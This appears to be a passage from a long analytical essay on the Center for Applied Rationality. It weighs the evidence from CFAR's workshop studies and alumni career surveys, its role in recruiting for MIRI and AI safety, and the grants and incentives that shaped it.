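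In 2016, Salamon considered whether CFAR should simply look for people who already had the skills, but there seemed to be too few of them. She thought anyone with enough rationality, competence and concern for the world would already have found a way to work on the most important problems, so the small number of people working on them was effectively an upper limit on how many such people existed. One reader objected that having a great effect on the world also takes luck and a talent for persuading people who are not thinking rationally. Another thought concern for others was much scarcer than rationality. Salamon's reasoning also assumes that a person with all three qualities would agree with her about which problems matter most. It implies that a brilliant and caring epidemiologist who looked into AI risk and decided to keep working on malaria must lack one of those qualities.

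To show that workshops persuade people, CFAR would need to know what participants believed and planned beforehand, and compare their later careers with those of similar people who didn't attend. A large difference would show that the workshops changed minds, but not that participants had become wiser, because bad arguments and pleasant company can change minds too. Salamon knew that people sometimes described the AI workshops as outreach. In 2019 she conceded that they led to career changes, but she thought their main purpose was to help people become more capable and less confused about AI.

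Changes in guests' views on AI would help to show whether the workshops trained people or persuaded them. Good reasoning sometimes leads people away from their teachers' views, particularly on a question as uncertain as AI risk. If the workshops were teaching people to reason well, some guests who arrived worried about AI should have left less worried and been able to explain why. If almost everyone moved towards MIRI's position, it could be because the position was right and the guests had come to see it, or because the workshops were mainly persuading people.

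## What CFAR's own studies and other evidence show

CFAR tried several times to measure the effects of its workshops. It ran a small randomised trial in 2012, surveyed attendees about a year after their workshops in 2014 and 2015, and examined its alumni's careers in 2016 and 2017. Its staff learned something about how attendees felt and worked afterwards, and a good deal about which jobs they took. They never compared attendees' research with that of similar people who had not attended.

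### The 2012 trial

In summer 2012 CFAR randomly chose which of a group of applicants could attend its first minicamps. It surveyed those it admitted and those it turned away, and did so again about a year later. Both groups had applied, so a difference between them could not be due to the kind of person who applies.

CFAR reported 15 people admitted and 17 controls in its December 2013 fundraising appeal. Vice's *The ‘Rationality’ Workshop That Teaches People to Think More Like Computers* describes a trial of 50 people, 25 of whom attended. CFAR's figures are probably correct for the randomised part. CFAR also surveyed other guests that summer and a comparison group from LessWrong, neither chosen at random, and Vice's total may include some of these people.

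A year after the workshop, attendees had not visibly improved in income, happiness or exercise. CFAR did find gains in emotional stability, which it measured with two questions about handling stress and getting nervous (*p* = .002), and in self-efficacy, people's belief that they can solve the problems they meet (*p* = .007). A *p*-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the workshop had no effect. Both values are low, but CFAR picked them out of a much larger number of measures that showed no clear effect. If a researcher tests forty measures that a workshop does not affect, about two will pass the usual threshold of .05 by luck.

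The trial was also too small to show much either way. With groups of 15 and 17, a difference must be about one standard deviation for a simple comparison to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, and that would be a very large effect for a four-day course. The trial would probably have missed an effect of 0.65 standard deviations, the average that Gollwitzer and Sheeran found for trigger-action plans. CFAR knew that the trial had little power and wanted it mainly to guide what it tested next. It promised to publish the details soon but had not done so by late 2015, when its staff agreed that this had been a mistake. It had also hoped to run a second trial if it could find the money.

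### The 2015 follow-up

CFAR dropped the control group for its largest study of workshop participants. In *2015 Longitudinal Study*, Dan Keys (2015) compared survey answers that people gave about a week before their workshop with those they gave about a year after it. They had attended workshops between February 2014 and April 2015. Of the 196 people who answered the first survey, 135 answered the second. They were 27 on average. Keys explained that a randomised study would have meant finding people who wanted to attend and keeping them away for a year, and that he could get a much bigger sample without one.

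He expressed each change in standard deviations of the scores before the workshop. An increase of 0.3 would move an average participant from the 50th percentile of those scores to the 62nd.

| Measure | Change after about a year |
|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 |
| Emotions help more than they hinder | 0.41 |
| Satisfaction with work, study or career | 0.36 |
| Rate of finding useful new techniques | 0.34 |
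| Feeling less stuck in life | 0.31 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 |
| Happiness | 0.19 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.17 |
| Self-efficacy | 0.16 |
| Emotional stability | 0.13 |
| Income | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Hours of productive work | −0.10 (not significant) |

Guests said they now found a helpful technique every 59 days, compared with every 98 days before. They did not hear about more techniques than before, but they tried more of them and kept a larger share. Satisfaction with romantic life also rose by 0.15, apparently because more people had a partner (67 per cent, up from 58). Single people in the second survey were about as dissatisfied as single people in the first.

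Keys acknowledged the study's problems and tested several of them. One was that people who had got nothing out of the workshop might have been less likely to answer the second survey. The first tenth of people to reply reported much larger benefits than everyone else, but among the rest, later replies showed only slightly smaller benefits than earlier ones. Extending that decline to the people who never replied reduced his overall measure of improvement from 0.54 to 0.51. CFAR also kept contacting the guests of the last two workshops until 88 per cent had answered, and their average was again 0.54. Even if nobody who failed to reply had changed, the effects would be 69 per cent of those in the table and the gain in self-efficacy would be 0.11, so missing replies alone don't account for the results.

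It is harder to say what would have happened to these people without a workshop. Most of the traits that rose do not normally rise in people's twenties. Conscientiousness does, but only by about 0.03 a year. Keys also compared people who answered the second survey after six months with those who answered after more than eighteen. If participants were simply maturing, those who answered later should have improved more, but they had not.

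This check helps rule out slow growth as an explanation, but not a quick recovery. Someone who signs up for a workshop because her life feels stuck may well feel better within six months whatever she does, and would then look much the same at eighteen. Keys considered this possibility, known as regression to the mean. He pointed out that many participants had booked months ahead and so had time to recover before the first survey. He also asked his colleagues whether participants tended to arrive at a high or low point in their lives. Five answered, all stressing how unsure they were. Their average guess was 0.4 on a scale from −10 to 10, very slightly towards a high point. A comparison group of people who had been accepted but couldn't attend that month would have been more useful, and CFAR could have formed one without turning anyone down.

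The answers were also self-reported. Among the questions on projects, the largest gain, 0.48, was for planning for obstacles in advance, which is what Murphyjitsu teaches. A guest who has learned that this is a good habit might rate herself higher on it without doing it more often. Keys made the same point and advised readers to put less weight on that item and on the one about emotions. He was still collecting ratings from guests' friends, which would have been a better guide.

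The evidence is strongest for gains in self-efficacy and emotional stability, which rose in both studies, one of which was randomised. The workshops probably made people somewhat calmer and more confident, but the effect seems to be small. It may come as much from new friends as from the classes, since Keys deliberately counted every way a workshop might change someone. The only evidence of gains in happiness and life satisfaction comes from the study without a control group. Participants enjoyed the workshops, giving an average of 9.3 out of 10 when asked whether they were glad they came.

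### Did anyone reason better?

CFAR wanted above all to help people form accurate beliefs, but this was the hardest thing for it to measure. In 2012 the staff interviewed guests about intellectual topics and scored their reasoning, but abandoned the method because the scores were unreliable. They also gave standard rationality tests to people at a LessWrong meetup, who scored so near the maximum that the tests could not have shown any improvement.

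The 2015 surveys included questions on four kinds of error. To avoid asking anyone the same question twice, Keys gave each question to half the participants before the workshop and to the other half afterwards. He could not detect three of the errors in his sample (overconfidence, anchoring on an irrelevant number, and being swayed by the form of a question), so there was no measured error for the workshop to reduce.

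The fourth was a puzzle. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? Most people say they cannot tell, because they aren't told whether Anne is married, but the answer is yes either way. If she is married, she is looking at George, who isn't, and if she is unmarried, Jack is looking at her. Of the half of guests tested before the workshop, 34 per cent got it right, compared with 43 per cent of the half tested afterwards. The difference could easily be chance (*p* = .31). With about sixty people in each half, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about half a standard deviation or more, so the result leaves open whether the workshops helped. Keys wrote that guests' "epistemics" had not been a focus of the study.

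Psychologists have done better with shorter and narrower courses. In a 2016 paper in *Judgment and Decision Making*, Welton Chang, Philip Tetlock and two colleagues reported on four years of forecasting tournaments in which they had randomly assigned some volunteers to a training module. The module took less than an hour and taught forecasters, among other things, to start from how often similar events have happened in the past. The trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6 to 11 per cent better than the controls'. If an untrained forecaster scored 0.20, a trained one would score between about 0.18 and 0.19. The gain was modest, but it took little training and appeared year after year on real questions about world politics.

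Carey Morewedge and colleagues (2015) tested whether a single training session could reduce biases such as the tendency to look only for evidence that supports what one already thinks. Some people played a computer game with practice and personal feedback, and others watched a video. Bias fell by at least 32 per cent immediately after the game and was still at least 24 per cent lower two months or more later. The video reduced bias less at first, but its effect lasted.

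Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested whether such training changes what people do when nobody has reminded them of it. They gave the game to 290 graduate students, who also had to solve a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Some students trained before the case and some after it, and they did not know that the two were connected. Those who had already trained were 29 per cent less likely to choose the inferior solution that fitted the initial hypothesis. Scheduling determined who trained first, so this evidence is slightly weaker than that from a randomised trial.

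Hans Korteling and colleagues (2021) searched for research on whether the effects of training against bias last and carry over to other situations, and found only twelve adequate studies. All twelve tested whether the effects lasted at least two weeks, and they usually did. Only one tested whether people applied what they had learned to a different kind of task. The reviewers concluded that there was not enough evidence that training helps people make better decisions in everyday life.

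This research gives Salamon some support on whether people can learn judgement, but less on whether better judgement carries over into alignment research. In the successful courses, people practised on problems with known answers or made forecasts that could soon be checked. A mathematician who has to decide which definition of an agent to work with is doing something rather different.

### What alumni said about their careers

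In January 2017, a month after deciding to focus on AI safety, CFAR (2017) published case studies of alumni working on existential risk. It asked them what they thought they would have done without CFAR. The case studies included separate sections on MIRI, Arbital and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns and funds research on existential risks.

Most of MIRI's staff had been to a workshop by then. Benya Fallenstein, who attended one in July 2013, had already collaborated with MIRI from the University of Vienna. MIRI had discussed hiring her, but leaving her doctorate felt wrong to her and she could not say why. While talking with a CFAR staff member, she used goal factoring to work out the reasons, saw that she could fix the problems, and took the job. When he was MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares credited her with much of MIRI's success in shifting to technical research,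 and with bringing him to MIRI.

The others were less certain that CFAR was the reason they joined MIRI. Patrick LaVictoire thought CFAR's existence had raised his chance of working at MIRI from about 30 per cent to about 60, but warned that he was probably not a good judge. Jessica Taylor thought she would probably have joined eventually without CFAR, and put the chance that she would not have at between 10 and 50 per cent. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, had already made progress on some of MIRI's problems when he came to the summer fellows programme in 2015. He had a year of his doctorate left, and finished it in five months after the programme. His best guess was that he would otherwise have joined MIRI half a year later, though he might have taken a university post instead.

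On these estimates, CFAR deserves three-tenths of the credit for recruiting LaVictoire and between a tenth and a half of the credit for Taylor. Its effect on Garrabrant was mostly a six-month difference in timing. These are large contributions to an institute with six research fellows, but counting each of the three as one researcher gained would overstate CFAR's effect by a factor of two or more.

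CFAR contributed less directly to FLI. Four of FLI's five founders were CFAR alumni. One of them, Victoria Krakovna, had attended a workshop in 2011 and then joined the rationalists in Boston, where she met two of the others and FLI found some of its first volunteers. FLI later organised the January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico that led to Elon Musk's $10 million. Max Tegmark, another founder, called CFAR "instrumental in the birth" of the institute. Krakovna guessed that without the rationality community FLI would probably not have been founded in the form it took, although some of the founders would most likely have done something else about existential risk. On this account, FLI mainly gained a network of people, and courage from seeing how many of them there were.

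All four people at Arbital were alumni too, and each thought CFAR had played a substantial part in bringing them there. Stephanie Zolayvar had been a software engineer at Google in Seattle, donating part of her salary to charity, and guessed that without CFAR she would still have been there. Arbital never became the forum for difficult arguments that its founders wanted, and LessWrong has since taken over its pages. The workshops may well have changed these four people's careers, but in 2017 nobody could have known whether the change did the world any good.

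CFAR picked these cases because they had gone well, so they cannot show how often a workshop changed someone's path. They are better evidence of how a workshop could do so, especially Fallenstein's story, which includes a specific technique, decision and date.

### Counting the alumni

Later in 2017 CFAR tried to count the alumni whose expected impact it had increased. It had surveyed all its alumni in May 2016 and again, with a revised survey, in June 2017. Its staff read the answers and decided whether each person was on a path that would do a lot of good, whether that path was substantially better than the old one, and whether CFAR had played a significant part in the change. CFAR (2017) called someone who met all three conditions an "increase in expected impact" and counted 159 among 894 alumni, or 18 per cent.

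Fifteen of these had worked at or with MIRI, and 19 with other organisations in AI or effective altruism, including OpenAI and DeepMind. Another 28 had taken steps towards technical work on AI safety but had no job or track record in it. Thirty-two were counted because they had donated at least $5,000 or planned to give at least 5 per cent of their income. The rest were working for CFAR or its summer camps, leading local groups, or pursuing other careers connected with effective altruism. The total therefore includes both people who had changed jobs and people who meant to. CFAR thought that some had gained more than a hundred times as much impact as others.

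About half the alumni never replied, and a quarter of those who did gave too little information for CFAR's staff to judge. CFAR counted all of these people as showing no increase, so it may have missed some real increases. But its own staff also decided whether CFAR deserved credit, which could have biased the results in its favor.

The staff then asked 29 of the most successful alumni for interviews and wrote profiles of 22. They left out two who did not reply or did not want a profile, and five whose paths CFAR did not seem to have affected much. They asked alumni what they would be doing if they had never come across CFAR. This was sensible, because asking whether a workshop helped invites a polite yes, whereas the flattering answer to their question is that one would be doing something valuable anyway. The profiles are private, so outsiders cannot check the judgements the staff based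 on them.

Twelve of the 22 were working directly on AI safety. All twelve knew about the subject before they came to CFAR, and it was already a major focus for eight of them. CFAR had also marked out most of the 22 as especially promising when they arrived.

### How selection can look like training

Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people apply for 100 places at a workshop. A hundred of the applicants are good at mathematics and already worried about AI, and half of them will be working in AI safety in three years whether or not they attend. Of the other 900, only 2 per cent will. The staff prefer the first group and give them 60 of the 100 places. The workshop has no effect on anyone.

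| | Attended | In AI safety three years later | Turned away | In AI safety three years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already worried about AI | 60 | 30 | 40 | 20 |
| Everyone else | 40 | 1 | 860 | 17 |
| Total | 100 | 31 (31%) | 900 | 37 (4%) |

Among people who were already worried about AI, half of those who attended the workshop and half of those who did not ended up working in AI safety, so it made no difference. The organisers can still truthfully say that 31 per cent of their alumni work in the field, and that alumni are more than seven times as likely to do so as rejected applicants. Many alumni will also sincerely thank the workshop.

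If the workshop does work, and raises the chance that someone who was already worried goes into AI safety from 50 per cent to 55, the share of alumni in the field rises from 31 per cent to 34. Someone who sees only that share cannot tell whether the workshop helped, because nearly all of it comes from who was invited.

CFAR's own comparisons have the same problem. Among people it knew to have been involved in effective altruism or the rationality community beforehand, 32 per cent had an increase in expected impact, compared with 14 per cent of the rest. Its special programmes on AI seemed to produce about 3.3 times as much impact per participant as mainline workshops, but they also admitted people who were more likely to go into the field. CFAR acknowledged that its predictors need not be causes, and that keen people might both attend more events and achieve more. It still concluded that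 these programmes and participants were especially likely to have high impact, which is a good reason for a recruiter to invite such people but does not show that they learned more.

The figure of 14 per cent is the strongest evidence that the workshops brought in people from outside. These people had no earlier involvement in the community, so it is harder to say that they would have ended up in the same place anyway. However, some may only have become donors, and the judgement that CFAR was responsible rests on what they told CFAR.

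### The view from a funder's survey

Open Philanthropy, which had funded CFAR, surveyed a wider group about what had influenced them. Eli Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* describes the survey, which he and Claire Zabel ran between September and November 2020. They invited people whom they or their advisers expected to do especially valuable work for the long-term future, much of it on AI. The 217 respondents typically spent perhaps three hours on the questions.

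In one part, Open Philanthropy asked people to name the four things in their lives that had most increased the good they could expect to do, and they could name anything. Fewer than 16 people, or about 8 per cent at most, named CFAR. The answers were so varied that this still placed CFAR fourth among all the organisations, writings, groups and individuals that Open Philanthropy counted. In other parts, people rated a list of 34 influences. Taking all the measures together, Open Philanthropy put CFAR in a second tier with OpenAI and LessWrong, whose members looked as important as the first tier on some measures and much less important on others. The first tier included the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours and Yudkowsky's writings.

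CFAR's score covers its mainline workshops as well as AIRCS and the summer fellows programme. When a respondent named one of the joint programmes, Open Philanthropy gave half the credit to CFAR and half to MIRI, as Salamon had recommended. Open Philanthropy says leaders of both organisations were also among those who commented on the survey's design. The survey was therefore not entirely independent of the people it assessed, though neither fact suggests bad intent.

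The survey also reached mainly people for whom things had worked out. Rose expected it to reveal little about people who had encountered these ideas and been put off altogether. Even so, respondents were more often negative about influences connected with the rationalists than about others. A survey like this can't show what would have happened without CFAR, and people's answers changed with the wording. When shown the list of influences, about a fifth of a sample of 50 left out one they had earlier put among the most important in their lives and chose a different one.

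This evidence supports CFAR's main claim about careers, and it comes from outside CFAR's staff. Some of the people a well-informed funder most wanted in the field thought CFAR was among the main reasons they could do their work. Together with the case studies, this makes it very likely that CFAR changed some careers and brought others forward by months or years. The number is unknown, and most of the people CFAR examined closely as successes were already heading toward this work.

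### The quality of the research

The only evidence of the effect on research itself comes from estimates by people who had been to CFAR or worked closely with it. According to CFAR's case studies, Soares attributed 5 to 10 per cent of MIRI's research output to its staff's gains in personal effectiveness. For a team of six, that equals an extra third to two-thirds of a person. He said, for example, that double crux had helped researchers work together. Taylor estimated that her own productivity had risen by 15 to 20 per cent, and described using an introspective technique called focusing when she was stuck on a problem. Garrabrant said that he now thought more about how he did research, and that a version of double crux for internal conflicts had given him a new way to see one question.

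These reports are specific enough to take seriously, but nobody can know how her own research would have gone without the training. People who like a method and use it often will tend to credit it when their work goes well. In September 2016 CFAR ran a workshop for machine-learning researchers, mainly to make them think more carefully about AI. This was as close as CFAR came to a direct test of its argument, but it wrote that it had "found it difficult to assess how well it achieved this aim".

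The best candidate for a result that CFAR helped to produce is *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Critch, Soares and Taylor. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and Taylor appear in the case studies, and Critch had co-founded CFAR. The paper deals with uncertainty about mathematics. For example, a sensible person who hasn't done the calculation might give a one in ten chance that the billionth digit of pi is a 7. Standard probability theory does not allow this, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from what she knows. The paper describes a procedure that treats the probabilities of mathematical statements as market prices, and keeps adjusting them so that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. The procedure is far too slow to use, but it shows that such reasoning is possible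 in principle.

Soares considered it MIRI's most important result in five years. CFAR probably contributed by helping Garrabrant arrive some months sooner and work with people he might not otherwise have approached. He was already making progress on MIRI's problems before he met CFAR's instructors, so his talent for that work did not come from their teaching.

In *2020 Updates and Strategy*, MIRI told supporters that the research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed, meaning that Yudkowsky and Soares no longer had enough hope for it to keep it at the centre of MIRI's work. MIRI had been hiring programmers for this research through AIRCS. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it thought alignment research, its own and other people's, was very unlikely to succeed in time. Its agent foundations researchers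 left MIRI that year.

It would be unfair to treat this as a verdict on rationality training. MIRI believes that the problem is extremely hard and that time is short, and even excellent researchers can fail at such a problem. Its researchers might have made even less progress without CFAR. MIRI's public admission that its main programme had not worked could even count in the training's favour, since many institutes would find that difficult. But the argument for sending researchers to CFAR was that better thinking would lead to progress where experiments could not. MIRI tried that idea for longer than anyone else, and by its own account it did not make the progress it needed.

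Other programmes now train alignment researchers in a more conventional way. The largest is probably MATS (originally ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which began in late 2021. Its participants spend about three months on a research project under an experienced mentor, and the course does not centre on rationality techniques. In 2025 MATS said that about 80 per cent of its alumni were working in AI safety. In CFAR's 2017 count, 62 out of 894 people, or 7 per cent, were at MIRI, at other AI and effective altruism organisations, or on their way into technical safety work.

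The comparison makes MATS look better than it should, because CFAR's mainline workshops were open to people with no interest in AI, whereas people apply to MATS because they want to do this research, and it rejects most of them. Its 80 per cent figure is open to the same doubt as the 31 per cent in the invented example. MATS does have a different advantage, because its participants usually finish with a piece of research. Outsiders can judge its quality, and mentors can do so while there is still time to change it.

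## Who paid for CFAR, and what its funders concluded

CFAR had a financial reason to study its alumni's careers. In July 2016, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) awarded CFAR just over $1 million. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality General Support* explains the decision and lists milestones to check before a renewal, including that CFAR publish measures of its impact, especially significant changes in alumni's plans. CFAR published its case studies and its count of alumni in 2017, and Open Philanthropy renewed the grant in January 2018.

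### The grants

CFAR's money came from workshop fees, individual donations and institutional grants. The amounts below come mainly from Open Philanthropy's grants database and from Timelines, which also gives the results of two public fundraisers.

| Date | Source | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | Future of Life Institute (FLI) | $111,757 | Workshop for promising AI students |
| May 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $304,000 | SPARC, the summer camp for gifted teenagers |
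| July 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $1,035,000 | General support for two years, including a European SPARC |
| May 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $340,000 | European Summer Program on Rationality |
| January 2018 | Public fundraiser | $759,829 | General support (target $740,000) |
| January 2018 | Open Philanthropy | $1,000,000 | General support for two years |
| January 2018 | Open Philanthropy | $560,000 | SPARC and related activities |
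| April 2019 | Long-Term Future Fund | $150,000 | General support |
| August 2019 | Private donor | $150,000 | Replaced a second Long-Term Future Fund grant |
| August 2019 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $110,000 | Not specified |
| November 2019 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $150,000 | Not specified |
| January 2020 | Public fundraiser | $225,552 | General support (target $200,000) |
| February 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $375,000 | Exit grant, about one year of operating support |
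| 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $700,000 | SPARC, for two years |
| Undated | MIRI | Not stated | Programmes for AI safety researchers |
| Undated | Jaan Tallinn | Not stated | Not specified |

CFAR lists the last two among its recent funders but gives no dates or amounts. Tallinn is a programmer who helped develop Skype and co-founded institutes that study existential risk.

Open Philanthropy's seven grants add up to $4,314,000, of which $2,410,000 was general support. The rest went to camps for teenagers.

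The table is incomplete for the other institutions. According to the EA Forum's entry on CFAR, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given the organisation more than $1.6 million by June 2022, and Effective Altruism Funds, which includes the Long-Term Future Fund, had given it more than $300,000. The Effective Altruism Funds total includes a grant from July 2018. The Survival and Flourishing Fund money came from funding rounds between late 2019 and early 2021, so CFAR received most of it after it had stopped its regular workshops. Some of that money may have been for other projects that used CFAR as their legal home.

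### Donors to both CFAR and MIRI

Salamon wrote for CFAR in 2025 that a large majority of its donations between 2012 and 2020 came from donors concerned about AI risk. They gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI and, to a lesser extent, for other AI safety efforts, or because they thought it would help with AI risk in other ways.

Several of CFAR's funders also supported MIRI directly. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, and the Long-Term Future Fund gave it $50,000 in the same round as its grant to CFAR. Oliver Habryka, who ran LessWrong and sat on the fund's committee, wrote up the fund's grants to MIRI and CFAR in its report *April 2019* (2019). He named FLI and Tallinn among MIRI's other funders. He also listed CFAR, along with LessWrong and the Sequences, among MIRI's attempts to teach its way of reasoning, although CFAR had been legally separate from MIRI for more than six years.

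The table allows a rough check of Salamon's statement. Excluding money for the camps, CFAR received about $2.8 million between 2015 and 2020 from institutions that prioritized AI risk. It received about $1.1 million from the two fundraisers and the private donor. Even if none of those individual donors cared about AI, the institutions would account for about 71 per cent of the total. The true share could be higher or lower, because this estimate omits the fundraisers of other years, the grant of July 2018, and whatever MIRI and Tallinn gave. Salamon's statement is better evidence than this estimate, because she led CFAR for much of the period and spoke with its donors.

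Her account of the donors' motives needs qualifying. The institutional donors hoped to fund other things besides recruiting for MIRI, and the two that explained their reasons at length did not put recruiting first.

### What Open Philanthropy paid for

Open Philanthropy was interested in the workshops mainly because it believed they introduced people to effective altruism or strengthened their ties to it. It hoped some participants would then change careers to reduce global catastrophic risks, work for EA organisations, or become scientists or entrepreneurs. It also valued CFAR's interest in bringing more people into work on AI risk. Its examples of success included FLI, the summer fellows programme and Wave, a startup that reduces the fees people pay to send money abroad. Wave's founder had described CFAR as influential in the company's success.

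It had a much lower opinion of how CFAR was run. It considered the management and operations "below the standards that we normally expect from our grantees", and had seen only limited improvement in two years, except perhaps in the 2015 fellows programme. CFAR's winter fundraiser that year had gone badly and left it with very small reserves.

The budget reflects this diagnosis. CFAR planned to spend $720,000, about 70 per cent of the grant, on organisational improvements: raising salaries, hiring an executive assistant and an operations specialist, paying outside accountants, and letting senior staff spend less time selling workshops. Another $100,000 would pay for workshop scholarships and $120,000 for the European camp. The remaining $95,000 would cover half the cost of a new employee, who would split their time between CFAR and SPARC. Open Philanthropy thought lack of money was part of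 the reason CFAR was not more professional, and saw a chance that the grant would change that.

Open Philanthropy's opinion of the fellows programme changed between making its decision and publishing its reasons. The value of recruiting for a research institute depends on how many people join who otherwise wouldn't have, and on how much good each of them does there. Open Philanthropy thought CFAR had done well at bringing in such people. It had found the good each would do hard to judge, and guessed that an additional researcher at MIRI might be quite valuable. It then evaluated MIRI, reviewing five papers and results from 2015 and 2016 that MIRI considered among its best, all on agent foundations. Afterwards it had a "substantially lower estimate" of what the recruiting was worth, though it was still quite unsure.

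This separates the quality of CFAR's work from the quality of the cause it served. A recruiter can find the people an institute wants and still do little good if the institute's research is unproductive. Open Philanthropy had strong reservations about MIRI's research but funded it anyway. It also thought the field needed more people with a background in AI or machine learning, and worried that CFAR might attract mainly people without one.

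Open Philanthropy planned to find out which changes in alumni's careers were due to CFAR, and how likely scholarship holders would have been to attend without the money. These were good questions about what difference CFAR and its scholarships made, but most of the evidence would have to come from CFAR, whose staff had a strong incentive to look for successes. Open Philanthropy also planned to ask groups working on AI risk whether CFAR's programmes had influenced any of their new staff or donors, which would have provided a partial check on CFAR's evidence.

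When Open Philanthropy renewed its support in 2018, it wrote that CFAR had "largely met its milestones for organizational improvement". It planned to judge the new grant mainly on whether CFAR provided adequate evidence that its programmes led people into better careers. Its stated reasons were again effective altruism and the supply of people to work on AI risk, and they did not mention MIRI. Open Philanthropy, CFAR's largest known institutional funder, evidently still thought CFAR worth funding despite the lower estimate of MIRI's value. This makes it hard to believe that it funded CFAR chiefly to supply MIRI with recruits.

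### Habryka's case for a smaller grant

The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations and has a committee decide how to spend them. Habryka recommended $150,000 for CFAR and declared a conflict of interest. He was technically a CFAR employee, because CFAR gave LessWrong operational support, and he worked in the same building. He felt free to criticise CFAR but was slightly reluctant to speak harshly about individuals.

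He credited the introductory workshops with three effects. Some participants, many of them already working on existential risk, had become much more competent. Others had moved from the edge of the community into close friendships with people in the field. Most important to him, CFAR had helped establish shared standards of good reasoning. Double crux, for example, had improved how people exchanged ideas and decided which projects deserved funding.

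Habryka connected these standards with AI risk. The early arguments that AI was dangerous seemed "weird" to many people and were hard to test by experiment. He thought that examining them at length took a group with the right habits and skills, and that CFAR had helped create one. This was useful if the arguments are sound, but the same habits could also let a group keep believing an unsound argument, since no experiment would correct it. Habryka's case for CFAR rests partly on his confidence that the arguments are sound.

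He was less sure about CFAR's future. Galef, Critch, Sabien and other early staff had left or were leaving, and he expected organisations to get a lot worse when that happened. He also wrote that Salamon had become less involved, but added after talking to her that he was no longer certain of this. The remaining staff did not seem excited about the introductory workshops or interested in running more. They also seemed more concerned with personal productivity than with true beliefs, so he feared CFAR would lose the benefits he valued most.

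Habryka recommended the money because CFAR might otherwise have had to lay off much of its staff. CFAR had decided not to hold a fundraiser in 2018 after a dispute within its community. He meant the grant to prevent drastic cuts until the next funding round, when he hoped to have a firmer opinion. He liked the AIRCS workshops for programmers but expected MIRI to fund those anyway. The fund gave MIRI only a third as much because MIRI's finances were already solid, although he praised its staff and wrote that he had a lot of trust in their decisions.

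Four months later he recommended another $150,000, which the private donor supplied instead. He still trusted CFAR's decisions in general but found its long-term plans confusing. He thought CFAR was deliberately avoiding simple measures of success. This could protect it from chasing whatever looked good to donors, but it also meant outsiders had to rely largely on their opinion of the people in charge.

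### The exit grant

Open Philanthropy ended its general support in February 2020 with a $375,000 "exit grant". On its page about the grant, it repeated almost word for word its 2018 explanation of why the workshops were worth funding, and gave no reason for stopping. It may have stopped because CFAR had lost senior staff and been through two public conflicts since the renewal, or because it was disappointed by the evidence on careers, but these are guesses. The pandemic was probably not the cause, because CFAR did not announce its break from workshops until June.

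Open Philanthropy may still have thought the workshops had value when it stopped funding them. Claire Zabel, who investigated the grant, also worked that autumn on the survey in which CFAR did fairly well. That result came too late to affect the decision, and it concerned CFAR's past work. A funder can think that an organisation once did a lot of good and still doubt that another year of support would do much more. Open Philanthropy was also willing to keep funding SPARC through CFAR, and gave the camp $700,000 in 2022. It had based its first SPARC grant largely on its good opinion of several instructors and of the camp as a whole, so it could judge the camp separately from CFAR.

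### Workshop fees

CFAR's income came from workshop fees as well as donations. Timelines lists nine main workshops in 2014 and four in 2015. If each had 25 guests paying the full $3,900, fees would have brought in $877,500 in 2014 and $390,000 in 2015. Open Philanthropy's general support from 2016 averaged $517,500 a year. Fees in a busy year could therefore match or exceed the largest grant, though they also had to cover food and accommodation, and guests with financial aid paid less.

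This limits what can be concluded from Salamon's statement, which was about donations. CFAR could not ignore people who came to improve their own lives, because it needed them to book places and recommend the workshop to friends.

However, the fees were not wholly independent of the cause. Salamon wrote that a significant part of workshop revenue came from effective altruists, who had heard that the workshops would make them better at doing good. Some may also have thought of CFAR as an EA organisation worth supporting. They objected less to the price because they regarded it as an EA expense. Donors also paid some of the fees. Open Philanthropy provided $100,000 for scholarships, which would have covered about 25 full places.

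### How the money shaped incentives

A participant who pays her own way can tell fairly soon whether the workshop has helped with the problem she brought. A donor worried about AI doesn't attend, and wants to know whether any participant later did useful work on AI safety. CFAR could satisfy such a donor by teaching well, but also by inviting people who were already likely to enter the field. Salamon later described judging participants by their promise for AI safety, which closely fits these incentives.

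In CFAR's second application to the Long-Term Future Fund, its staff wrote that recruitment was the form of CFAR's impact that outsiders could see most easily, and probably the most important. They counted 16 graduates who had gone to MIRI and three on OpenAI's safety team. This count would not have included people who came to reason better about other fields, such as chemistry, after a workshop.

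Participants did not pay to attend AIRCS, and MIRI gave CFAR money for programmes aimed at AI safety researchers. MIRI was in effect the customer, buying both teaching for candidates and access to them. As AIRCS and the fellows programme took up more of CFAR's time, fees from the public gave its staff less reason to attend to people outside those programmes.

MIRI's plans for CFAR had pointed towards AI from the start, so donors who shared MIRI's concerns had good reason to choose it. Their money probably did more to keep CFAR on that course than to set it. Thirteen months after the December 2016 announcement, Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $1 million. Returning to a neutral mission would have meant replacing most of the institutional grants. Salamon has since given up this way of raising money, and writes that if the new model fails she will close CFAR rather than go back to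 the old one.

### Lightcone and the FTX claim

CFAR also received money that had little to do with its workshops, because it was the fiscal sponsor of Lightcone Infrastructure, the group that runs LessWrong. A fiscal sponsor is a charity that accepts and holds donations for a project that manages its own work. Habryka wrote in 2019 that LessWrong did its own hiring and fundraising, even though he was technically on CFAR's staff.

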